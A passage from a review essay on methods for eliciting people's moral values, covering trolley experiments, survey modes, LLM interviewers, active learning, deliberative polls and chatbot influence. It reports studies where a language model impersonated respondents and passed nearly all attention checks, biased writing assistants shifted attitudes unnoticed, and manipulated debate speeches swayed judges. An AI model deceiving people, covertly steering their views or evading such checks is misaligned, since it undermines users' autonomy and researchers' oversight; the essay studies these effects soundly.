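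A second experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues helps separate these influences. It used a longer written description of the situation, a computer version with all 20 rounds, and a third version in which participants also met the stranger and felt the sample shock. The money and the stranger's shocks were imaginary in all three. People kept more money with each successive version, and in the last they kept nearly the same amount as in the real task.

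FeldmanHall and colleagues had attributed their first result to the temptation of real money. But people in the last version had no money in front of them and kept just as much, which suggests that the rounds, the meeting and the sample shock had more influence than the consequences. The groups were small (15 people in the last version and 20 in the real task), so the comparison could have missed a difference of about £3. Still, the result is fairly good news for surveys, because the longer description alone changed people's answers, so a written question can evidently supply some of the missing context.

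*Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, a brain-imaging version of the experiment, also found a difference between the two kinds of decision. Both activated a network associated with concern for others, but hypothetical decisions also engaged areas involved in imagination, and real ones engaged the amygdala, which is important for emotion. People seem to reach the two decisions through partly different processes, though the scans don't show which decision they would stand by.

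### One mouse or five

In a trolley problem, the person deciding gains nothing either way. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged one with live mice. They brought 192 students at Ghent University, one at a time, into a room where a shock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read about this situation, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. Only 16% of the students in the room did not press it.

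All the students had also rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save many in ten written dilemmas. These ratings predicted who would press the imaginary button (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection). The connection with the real button was weaker (1.35) and not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting what people do.

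That conclusion was too strong. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant connection in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the two connections differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and his co-author Arne Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply, but noted that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. By their own calculation, the data made a real difference only about one and a half times as credible as no difference.

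The study's timing also favoured the imaginary button. Readers answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, but the other students entered the room one or two weeks later. Answers to the same dilemma correlate at only about 0.66 after a week, so some of the connection would probably have faded even if the second question had also been on paper. The students who entered the room also doubted that the shock was real. They said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no mouse would get a shock, though leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

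Virtual reality can also make a dilemma more vivid. In *Virtual Morality*, Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2016) put people on a simulated footbridge next to a large man, with a trolley approaching five others. In two experiments, more people pushed him than endorsed pushing him after reading the story. But the task changed along with the medium, because readers only had to judge the act, while people wearing the headset had to carry it out. Bostyn and colleagues noted the same pattern in their experiment with mice, which is hard to reconcile with Greene's dual-process theory. If strong emotion makes people refuse to harm, they should refuse more often when they can see the victim than when they read about one.

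Vividness does not always work in that direction. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people who feel physically closer to a potential victim are less willing to sacrifice that person. Bostyn's group found no such effect when they used people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock, this time a real one, or redirect it to a third. How close participants stood to these people made no significant difference to their choices.

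In these experiments, answers to written dilemmas predicted behaviour to some extent. The paper's abstract says they did so "moderately", while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Participants chose a second time after watching the first shock, and about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

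The other two-thirds repeated their choice, but Bostyn reports that the first decision did not help to predict the second. This much repetition would be expected even if the two decisions were unrelated. If 79% of people redirect the shock each time regardless of what they did before, 33% will switch between rounds (2 × 0.79 × 0.21). The participants' explanations suggest that many were following a principle of fairness over time. A single written dilemma can't reveal this principle because nobody in it has suffered yet.

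*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) provides the best evidence that answers to written dilemmas predict later choices. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered written trolley problems four or five years earlier and had them decide about other participants' $1 bonuses. The bonuses appeared as bags of money on two tracks, and pulling a lever destroyed those on the side track instead of those on the main one. People who had always minimized deaths in the old problems were more likely to minimize lost bonuses. Those who had let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed.

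The stake was only a dollar, and some of the choices were not dilemmas. With one bag on the main track and none on the side track, pulling the lever saves the bag without losing another. A careless reader could get such a case wrong both times, and the matching answers would then reflect consistent inattention rather than a stable value. Dickinson found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were less likely to make these mistakes, which fits that explanation.

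### A survey that matched real votes

The strongest evidence in favour of written surveys comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to give individual foreign residents citizenship. Voters received leaflets briefly describing applicants' traits, such as their country of origin, education and time in Switzerland, and then voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto surveyed people from the same population about invented applicants with the same kinds of traits. They then compared how much each trait influenced the survey answers with how much it had influenced the votes.

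The researchers' best design showed two applicants side by side and produced estimates within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. If coming from a certain country had raised an applicant's chance of rejection by 10 points in the referendums, a 2-point error would put the survey's estimate at 8 or 12. Other designs were less accurate, so the results depended partly on how the researchers laid out the question.

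The survey may have done so well because the voters had also decided from a few written facts about people most of them had probably never met. The survey removed the consequences of the decision but little of the information. FeldmanHall's experiments are consistent with this, since using imaginary money made little difference once participants had met the stranger and felt a shock. Surveys should therefore predict real choices better when people choose from a written description, as a committee reading applications does, than when the choice involves someone in the room.

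The Swiss comparison uses averages over many voters, which can match even when individuals answer one way and vote another. The votes are also open to criticism because country of origin strongly influenced them. A survey that shows the same influence may be reproducing prejudice that some voters would reject on reflection.

### Whether to believe the words or the deed

When people say one thing and do another, what they said may still reflect their values. One of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement was that the judge should not stand to gain. Unlike the readers, the people who kept £12.52 did stand to gain. Someone who keeps the money and is ashamed of it has shown that she can be tempted, but not that she thinks £12 is worth a stranger's pain.

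But Rawls also wanted judges to know the facts, and people in the real task knew more. They had met the stranger and had some idea of what the shock felt like. In the mouse experiment nobody had anything to gain, so temptation can't explain why more people pressed the real button than the imaginary one. Perhaps seeing five mice made the number matter more, in which case the real choice is the better guide to what people value. Or those who only read about the mice may have wanted to appear gentle, a possibility that Bostyn and colleagues raise. In that case the written answers are misleading for a reason that has little to do with missing context.

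Students who had approved of sacrifices in the written dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision in the room. So their written answers gave some indication of how they regarded the act, even though the answers were poor predictors of whether they would perform it. A more direct test of which response better reflects people's values would be to contact them some days later, show them both their written answer and their real choice, and ask which one they stand by. If most people in the shock experiment said they should have paid more, the written answer would look like the better measure.

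The right comparison also depends on what researchers want to know. Three other critics, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang, argued that only some people ever face anything like a trolley problem, but that people do judge those who face one. Bostyn thinks such situations are more common, and counts every white lie as one. But he agrees that people's thinking about hypothetical dilemmas is worth studying even if their answers don't predict their behaviour, partly because those answers affect how people see one another's moral character. The kidney survey also asks people to judge a decision that others will make. A hospital needs to know what rule people think it should follow, and a participant's answer on a form could be a better guide to that than her behaviour at a bedside with one patient's family watching. The family's presence might tell her something important about the patient, or it might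 just make her favour whoever she can see.

### Reading in a foreign language

Text can lose some of its force even when its content stays the same. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave people trolley problems in either their native language or a foreign one they had learned. In the larger of two experiments, with 725 speakers of Spanish and English, 18% of those reading in their native language said they would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 44% of those reading in the foreign language. Language made no difference to the lever problem, where about 80% of both groups said they would act.

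Confusion alone can't explain this. If people confused by the foreign language had answered at random, they would have had to make up about 81% of the group to raise approval from 18% to 44%. Their answers would also have lowered approval of pulling the lever from 80% to about 56%, which didn't happen.

Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) ran six experiments to test whether reading in a foreign language makes people think harder about the number of lives or weakens their emotional reaction to killing. Their results supported the second explanation. Michał Białek and colleagues (2019) separated the influences on people's answers in more detail and found that foreign-language readers were less sensitive to both moral norms and consequences. On that evidence, more people approve of the push in a foreign language because the story affects them less, not because they have become more committed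 to saving lives.

The effect has held up, though it is usually smaller than in Costa's experiment. In a 2021 meta-analysis of the published experiments, Circi and colleagues found a small average shift towards sacrificing one person to save several. Čavar and Tytus (2018) found no shift among people who spoke their second language very well and were at home in the culture. When a survey puts questions in English to people around the world, differences between countries in willingness to accept a sacrifice may partly reflect how many people were reading in a second language.

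### What people will type but not say

Leaving out the interviewer also has advantages, because people hide embarrassing facts from someone whose opinion of them they care about. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) tested this on recent graduates of an American university. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice or a web form, asked about matters such as poor grades at the university, and checked the answers against its records.

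Graduates admitted more on the web than to an interviewer, and records showed that their web answers were also more accurate. Answers given to a recorded voice fell in between. Without the records, nobody could have known that the less flattering answers were more accurate, because people may also exaggerate their faults when nobody is listening. There are no such records for checking answers about moral values. But someone who thinks a drinker deserves a kidney less than a non-drinker probably finds it easier to mark this on a form than to say it to a stranger who might drink.

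Writing seems to help people answer carefully and candidly, even when a human interviewer asks the questions. Michael Schober and colleagues (2015) had 634 iPhone users answer 32 survey questions by text message or by voice, with either a human interviewer or an automated system asking. With both kinds of interviewer, people who texted gave fewer rounded numbers, varied their ratings more within a block of questions, and revealed more sensitive information. People who text can take their time, and nobody nearby can overhear their answers. Rounded numbers and identical ratings are typical signs of satisficing, which may therefore be even more common in speech than in writing.

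Typed and spoken answers differ most when people can say whatever they like. Konstantin Gavras and colleagues (2022) asked 2,402 smartphone users open questions about politics and randomly assigned them to type or record their answers. The two kinds of answer differed in length, structure, sentiment and topics. The researchers judged the typed answers more deliberate and the spoken ones more spontaneous, which favours typing if the aim is to collect considered judgements. Speech may be better for hearing everything that bears on a person's view, since people generally say more than they type. But Melanie Revilla and colleagues (2020) found that people skip a question more often when asked to answer it by voice, so a survey that required spoken answers would lose some respondents.

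Typed answers also lose tone. In experiments by Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005), people sent one another sincere or sarcastic statements by voice or email. Listeners could tell which was which about three-quarters of the time, but readers did little better than guessing. The writers had expected readers to do about as well as the listeners did. A participant who types "Sure, just let the old people die" may therefore not realize that a researcher could count her as a supporter of age limits.

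Hesitation is easier to recover, because a computer can record how long each answer takes. In the kidney studies, slower answers were slightly less stable, so a long delay is some evidence that a person found the choice hard. But we can't tell from the delay why the choice was hard, or whether the person was simply interrupted.

### One word for several values

Typed answers to open questions tend to be brief, and a single word in a brief answer can stand for quite different values. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote about how an AI model should behave. The participants were all paid online workers who answered in English, and their answers averaged 40 words, or about 15 seconds of speech.

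Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Most people who asked for it just used words like "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present every side so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some also wanted to hear things that are unpopular or politically incorrect.

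Suppose someone asks an AI model about a medical theory that nearly all doctors reject. A person who trusts expert sources wants the model to say the theory is wrong, while a person who wants every side presented expects a fair summary of the case for it. Both would call the reply they wanted truthful. If a survey offered "truthful" as a box to tick, or a researcher counted the word in their typed answers, the two would appear to agree.

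Readers of the answers face the same difficulty. Two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers into about 50 values, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They differed notably over a category that combined helpfulness, friendship and love. "Helpful" is easy to sort differently because it can describe a good search engine or a kind neighbour. So when a person's view appears under the wrong heading in the final table, the reader may have misunderstood the answer.

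What people leave out is just as hard to interpret. Nobody in the sample asked for forgiveness, but that doesn't mean nobody values it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as what came to mind first, and point out that people may not mention things they take for granted. The 49% is therefore closer to a minimum for the share who want an AI to be truthful. The question also suggested some answers. It gave professional help and storytelling as examples of situations in which the AI might behave differently, and people often mentioned those two.

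People's choices would not have shown what they meant by truth either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at 50 of the same project's conversations between participants and AI models. Twelve contained factual claims from a model, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases, the participant preferred the reply with the most mistakes. These participants may well have wanted the truth and failed to recognise it. If so, a developer who relied on their choices alone would have misjudged their values. Another participant dismissed correct statements about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

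Some of the typed answers contained distinctions that a choice between two replies could not have captured. People wrote that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", or that it should avoid abusive language unless the user requested it. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should behave like a human. Of those, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Researchers could keep this detail and reduce the ambiguity by asking for an example along with the principle. They would learn much more about what a person means by "truthful" if she also wrote one reply she would call truthful and one she would not.

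### Answers that a language model wrote

All of this assumes that the person who received the question wrote the answer, which has been less certain since the release of ChatGPT. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) asked people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, whether they had ever used language models to help them answer open survey questions, and 34% said they had. Models could write a much smaller share of the answers in any one survey, because the 34% includes everyone who reported ever using one. But some people probably hid their use, perhaps because they feared losing paid work.

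Zhang and colleagues also compared answers people had written before ChatGPT existed with answers language models gave to the same questions. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. A survey with many such answers will make people look more agreeable and more united than they are. Suppose 49% of people would ask an AI to be truthful, but a language model answering for them would always give that answer. If models wrote a fifth of the answers, the survey's figure would be 59% (0.8 × 49% + 20%).

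Asking people not to use a language model helps somewhat. In work published in 2025, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of online workers used one when they had to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use a model and adding obstacles, such as blocking copy and paste, together cut this share by about half. However, the summaries left out more of the essential information when the researchers had asked workers not to use a model. Summaries are tedious to write, and people may be more willing to answer for themselves when the question is about their own values.

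Ratings and choices can also be faked. Sean Westwood (2025) built a program that used a language model to complete whole surveys as if it were a person of a given age, income and background. It passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to catch inattentive respondents. The study doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean that passing such checks is no longer good evidence that a person answered. It also weakens the common argument that consistent answers can be trusted. Consistency between sessions counted in favour of the participants in the kidney studies, but a program that always chose the younger patient would be more consistent than any of them.

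An answer written with a language model's help can still show what a person values. Someone who writes English with difficulty may know exactly what she thinks and use a model to put it clearly. Someone else may paste in the question and submit whatever comes back. The two answers could be word for word the same, but only the first is evidence of the person's values. To tell the answers apart, a researcher could ask each person a week later, without the text in front of them, to judge a new case that their answer ought to settle.

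## Interviews, chatbots and group deliberation as ways to draw out values

An interviewer or chatbot can respond to a person's answers, while a survey form has a fixed sequence of questions. Suppose a participant in the kidney survey says that age shouldn't matter, then chooses the younger patient every time. The interviewer or chatbot could explain what "skin cancer in remission" means for a patient's chances, ask whom she would choose if the older patient stood to gain more years of life, and point out that her choices conflict with what she said about age.

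Clarifying a question can greatly improve answers about facts. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad (1997) had people answer telephone questions about invented households, so that the researchers knew the correct answers. Some interviewers had to read out the questions and leave the interpretation to the respondent, while others could explain what the terms meant. When it was unclear how a question applied, such as whether a floor lamp counts as furniture, explanations raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 87%. Allowing explanations also made the interviews much longer.

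Moral terms have no official definitions, so a questioner who explains them may be taking a side. If a participant asks what a "fair" allocation is, "everyone gets an equal chance" and "the sickest patient goes first" are both answers to the moral question. The questioner's choice of cases can also influence her answers. Mentioning a grandmother who is raising a small child makes the older patient's claim look stronger, while mentioning a teenager who has never been well makes it look weaker. Pointing out a conflict between her answers suggests that she ought to give one up, and she may give up whichever one the questioner seems to doubt. In the dumbfounding interviews, students withdrew reasons they still believed.

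### Language models as interviewers

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their choices. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4 read a description of the topic and wrote a question. In one version it asked open questions, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it invented cases for the person to judge.
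2. The person typed an answer of any length, and GPT-4 wrote the next question after reading the exchange so far.
3. When the time was up, the person judged a set of new cases.
4. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated, for each new case, the probability that the person had said yes.

The three topics were which articles people would read online, what counts as a valid email address, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. One participant approved of stealing to feed a starving child but not of stealing from a closed shop when the thief could afford to pay, because breaking in would damage the shop. A person who just wrote down her views on theft might not have mentioned damage.

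The researchers scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 had assigned to the person's actual answer. If it assigned an 80% chance to a yes, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. They then measured how much and how quickly the scores rose above those GPT-4 got without an interview.

On the question about bread, the interviews improved the predictions, but not significantly more than having people write a short paragraph about their views, perhaps because each method had only 20 to 30 participants. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and they generally found the interviews with yes-or-no questions or cases to judge less demanding.

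Li and colleagues measured how well an interview predicted people's answers and how much effort it took, but not whether those answers were stable. The predicted answers were also written, and people gave them minutes after the interview. An interview could predict these answers well and still fail to predict what people would think after learning more about the subject.

The researchers checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's views. For each new case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and saw no shift. This suggests the interviews didn't cause a large shift in one direction. It doesn't rule out a smaller shift, given the size of the groups, or changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

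Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) later tried much longer interviews. An AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a language model then used the transcripts to predict their answers to a large social survey. The predictions matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of her answers, that means predicting 68% of them correctly. This is a better standard than simple accuracy because it allows for people's inconsistency.

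Interviews have done worse at predicting answers to dilemmas. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten broad questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as versions of the trolley problem and decisions about sharing money, and GPT-5 tried to predict the answers:

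| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the whole interview | 40.0% |

The interviews did not detectably improve accuracy, and the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds, accuracy was 40.2% with tailored questions and 39.4% with fixed ones.

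To find out why, Su and colleagues had another language model search the transcripts for evidence GPT-5 could have used. In 85% of the errors, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did raise GPT-5's success rate at guessing people's personality types from 33% to 54%. So an interviewer can learn a good deal about someone's personality but not what they would do in a particular dilemma. Researchers who want to know how people would allocate kidneys should ask about that directly, as Li and colleagues did when they asked about bread.

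Participants answered each dilemma only once, so the highest accuracy a predictor could have reached is unknown. Inconsistent answers are unlikely to explain an accuracy of 40%, though, because people in the kidney studies usually repeated even their controversial choices.

### Choosing the most informative question

In active learning, a program calculates which question should tell researchers most, rather than leaving the choice to a language model. It fits a model to the person's answers so far, finds a comparison whose answer it can't confidently predict, and asks about that one next. If a participant has always favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, the program might ask her to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker. The aim is to learn, with far fewer questions, how much weight she gives to age and to drinking.

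Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that this relies on three assumptions which may not hold for moral judgements. The person's preferences have to stay the same during the questioning, the program has to use the right form of model, and the answers can't be too noisy. The researchers simulated people who broke each assumption, then compared two active learning methods with asking random questions:

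| Simulated people | Result |
|---|---|
| Changed their weights partway through | With five features per patient, the better method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse. |
| Used if-then rules, combinations of features or facts the program lacked | The advantage over random questions shrank as the mismatch grew, and sometimes disappeared. |
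| Had fixed weights but made slips when answering | The better method kept its advantage. |
| Had weights that varied from one question to the next | Active learning had little or no advantage unless the variation was small. |

A change of preferences does so much damage because the program uses early answers to choose later questions. Suppose someone begins by weighing ten features and then decides that only years of life matter. The program keeps asking questions meant to refine weights she has abandoned, whereas random questions don't depend on her earlier answers. In the later kidney study led by Keswani, many participants did change in this way, relying on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on.

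Active learning also tends to select close calls, which people answer least consistently. A follow-up choice can favour the right account of a person's values by about 6 to 1 if she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, but by only 1.5 to 1 if she gives it 60%.

Active learning worked well in Keswani and colleagues' simulations when the noise was small and the model roughly right, and they did not conclude that researchers should give it up. But simulations can't show how often real people break those assumptions. Researchers could find out by repeating a few questions and mixing in some random ones. If a model fitted to the answers to the actively chosen questions predicted the answers to the random ones badly, the early answers might have led to poorly chosen later questions.

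### A graph of wiser values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to find out what people care about rather than to predict their choices. This was the study in which most of the 500 Americans interviewed felt well represented. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers define values as criteria that people use in choosing and don't treat merely as a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but she values one where they can talk intimately. In practice, the chatbot asked people what they pay attention to when they make a hard choice:

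1. The participant picked a difficult request to an AI system and said what the system should consider when replying. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework.
2. GPT-4 asked what she pays attention to in such choices. If she replied with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. If she was stuck, it could ask about a time when she had lived by the value, or about someone she admired.
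3. GPT-4 summarised her answers on a "values card", with a title and a list of things to pay attention to. She could edit the card until she was satisfied.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
5. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They then ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, which gives a high score to values that many arrows point to, especially arrows from other high-scoring values.

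The interviews usually took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The cards deal fairly well with the problem of one word standing for several values. "Honesty", for example, can mean matching one's claims to the evidence, choosing words that others won't misunderstand, or saying what feels true even when it is hard. Each meaning gets its own card.

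The researchers hoped the ranking would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. Among 60 participants who said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one example, and only 22% of the 60 had expressed that value.

Klingefjord and colleagues measured success mainly by participants' satisfaction. Most participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. Neither result shows whether people would express the same value on another day or act on it. The experiments with swapped answers showed that people can also endorse a view they never gave, so their approval of a card written by GPT-4 is weak evidence that they already held the value.

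When participants saw cards from several scenarios and chose the ones that would be wise in their own scenario, they chose cards from that scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it may also mean the cards are so agreeable that people will endorse them almost anywhere.

GPT-4 may also have influenced the arrows, because the researchers had it write each story so that the change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge the risk of bias. They could test for it by writing a second story in which the person moves the other way, and giving each story to a random half of participants. If 80% approved of the move from A to B and 20% approved of the reverse, the arrow would reflect a judgement about the values, but if 80% approved of both, it would reflect the storytelling. The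 graph has few loops, but that doesn't rule out bias, since stories that consistently favoured certain values would also produce few loops.

The interview can also leave out part of what a person believes. Someone who starts with "abortion is murder" may end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. She may sincerely care about that, but the card doesn't record that she thinks abortion is wrong. Two people could both approve of the card and still disagree about abortion.

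A separate project, *AI and My Values* (2026), looked at how well language models pick up people's values from casual conversation. It too relied on users' perceptions of how well the models did.

### Deliberation in groups

Other members of a group can also raise considerations a person has overlooked, and they often believe the arguments they make. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll for this purpose. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and reads briefing materials that advisers from different sides have checked. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, put questions to competing experts and answer the questionnaire again. The organisers don't ask them to reach agreement.

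In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend event called America in One Room. The participants discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while a comparison group stayed at home and answered the same questions. The participants' views changed a great deal. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live legally in the US fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive proposals. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided them.

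*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reports that about a year after the event, participants differed from the comparison group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers traced this difference to greater political engagement. This doesn't show that the new answers lasted, because a person can stay interested in politics while returning to her old view of immigration.

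The comparison group shows that the weekend changed people's opinions, but not whether facts, arguments or social pressure changed them, because everyone who attended got all three. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) looked for signs of pressure in 21 deliberative polls. If people were giving in to their group, their views should have become more alike, shifted towards an extreme or moved towards those of more privileged members. They found no strong or regular pattern of any of these, only a faint tendency for views to become more alike. Poor briefing materials could still have misled every group in the same way. To test for that, organisers could randomly assign groups briefings by different authors and compare their opinions afterwards.

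Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, replaced the discussion with an AI mediator. People in small groups in the United Kingdom typed their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. Participants criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge.

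Participants only typed and read, so even this kind of group deliberation can happen in writing. But a statement that most of a group accepts is not evidence of what any one member values, and people may accept it because it leaves out what they disagree about. It is also unclear why people's views converged. They might have learned from one another's reasons or deferred to a fluent summary. The researchers measured convergence at the end of the process, so they could not tell whether it lasted.

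### How chatbots change the answers

Chatbots can easily influence people's moral judgements. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed participants one of these replies, chosen at random, before a trolley problem. Participants tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but about 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it.

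In a later experiment, Krügel's group found that people followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons. This makes it less likely that a good argument had persuaded them. People who follow such advice may also end up with inconsistent judgements. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, instructed three fairly small language models to follow a particular ethical theory and gave them rephrased moral questions. In the worst cases, 78% of answer pairs were contradictory.

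A chatbot can have this effect without giving advice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to suggest text favouring one side. People who used it leaned towards that side in both their posts and a later attitude survey, and most didn't notice the bias. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports later findings that warnings did not prevent this influence, and that an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

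Some of the changes chatbots cause last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which five minutes with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later. A neutral chatbot had no such effect, though people found the two about equally likeable and convincing. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion by chatbots on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. In the conversations they followed up, more than a third of the immediate change remained after a month. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

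A lasting change can also be an improvement. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Participants' belief dropped by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Researchers can call this an improvement because they can check the facts behind a conspiracy theory, which they can't do for a moral view such as who deserves a kidney.

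Rahman and colleagues went on to test chatbots that did not argue for a side. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wants to stay. Participants wrote advice about each dilemma and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend a decision. The other 50 instead read a fixed text, written by the same models, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

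The researchers scored how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social values, such as caring for others and tradition. They then calculated:

effect of the conversation = change among people who chatted − change among people who read the text

The effect is the change in the chat group's score minus the change in the readers' score. Effects were between 0.31 and 0.43 on a scale based on six-point ratings, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. All three chatbots shifted people towards personal values. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the effect had almost disappeared.

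Rahman and colleagues could not determine whether this temporary shift made the answers better or worse. The conversations may have helped people notice personal considerations they cared about, or may have focused on those considerations too much. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict who shifted, so asking them whether it was fair would not have identified whose answers had changed. An interviewer who records people's values straight after such a conversation may partly be recording its effects.

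### Bias in judging debates

Irving and Askell hoped that a debate between two AI systems would protect people from being misled, since each system has a reason to expose the other's bad arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches, sometimes the correct side's and sometimes the wrong side's, to exploit a weakness in human judgement. They framed the case early, added length, used jargon or included fallacies.

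Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points from a neutral starting point towards the side that used the tricks, so moving them from one side to the other changed the verdicts by about 17 points. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less influence.

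People who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so they may just have been more willing to find fault with the side they had rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may be due to the first two being easier to solve rather than to speaking order.

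Liu and colleagues could count mistakes because every story had a known culprit. In a debate about whether age should affect who gets a kidney, jargon or an early framing could change the verdict in the same way, but nobody could look up the correct answer. Researchers could still detect the influence by giving the same tricks to the other side and checking whether the verdicts shifted toward that side.

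### Telling help from steering

The same approach could test any questioner. In the case of the kidney survey, an experiment might work like this:

1. Randomly assign people to four groups. One talks with a chatbot that leans slightly towards favouring the young, one with a chatbot that leans the other way and one with a chatbot told to be neutral. The fourth answers a fixed list of questions.
2. Ask everyone straight afterwards whether age should count, and have them choose between several pairs of patients.
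3. Some weeks later, give everyone the same medical facts, the best arguments from both sides and plenty of time. Then ask the general question again, along with new pairs of patients, without showing people their earlier answers.

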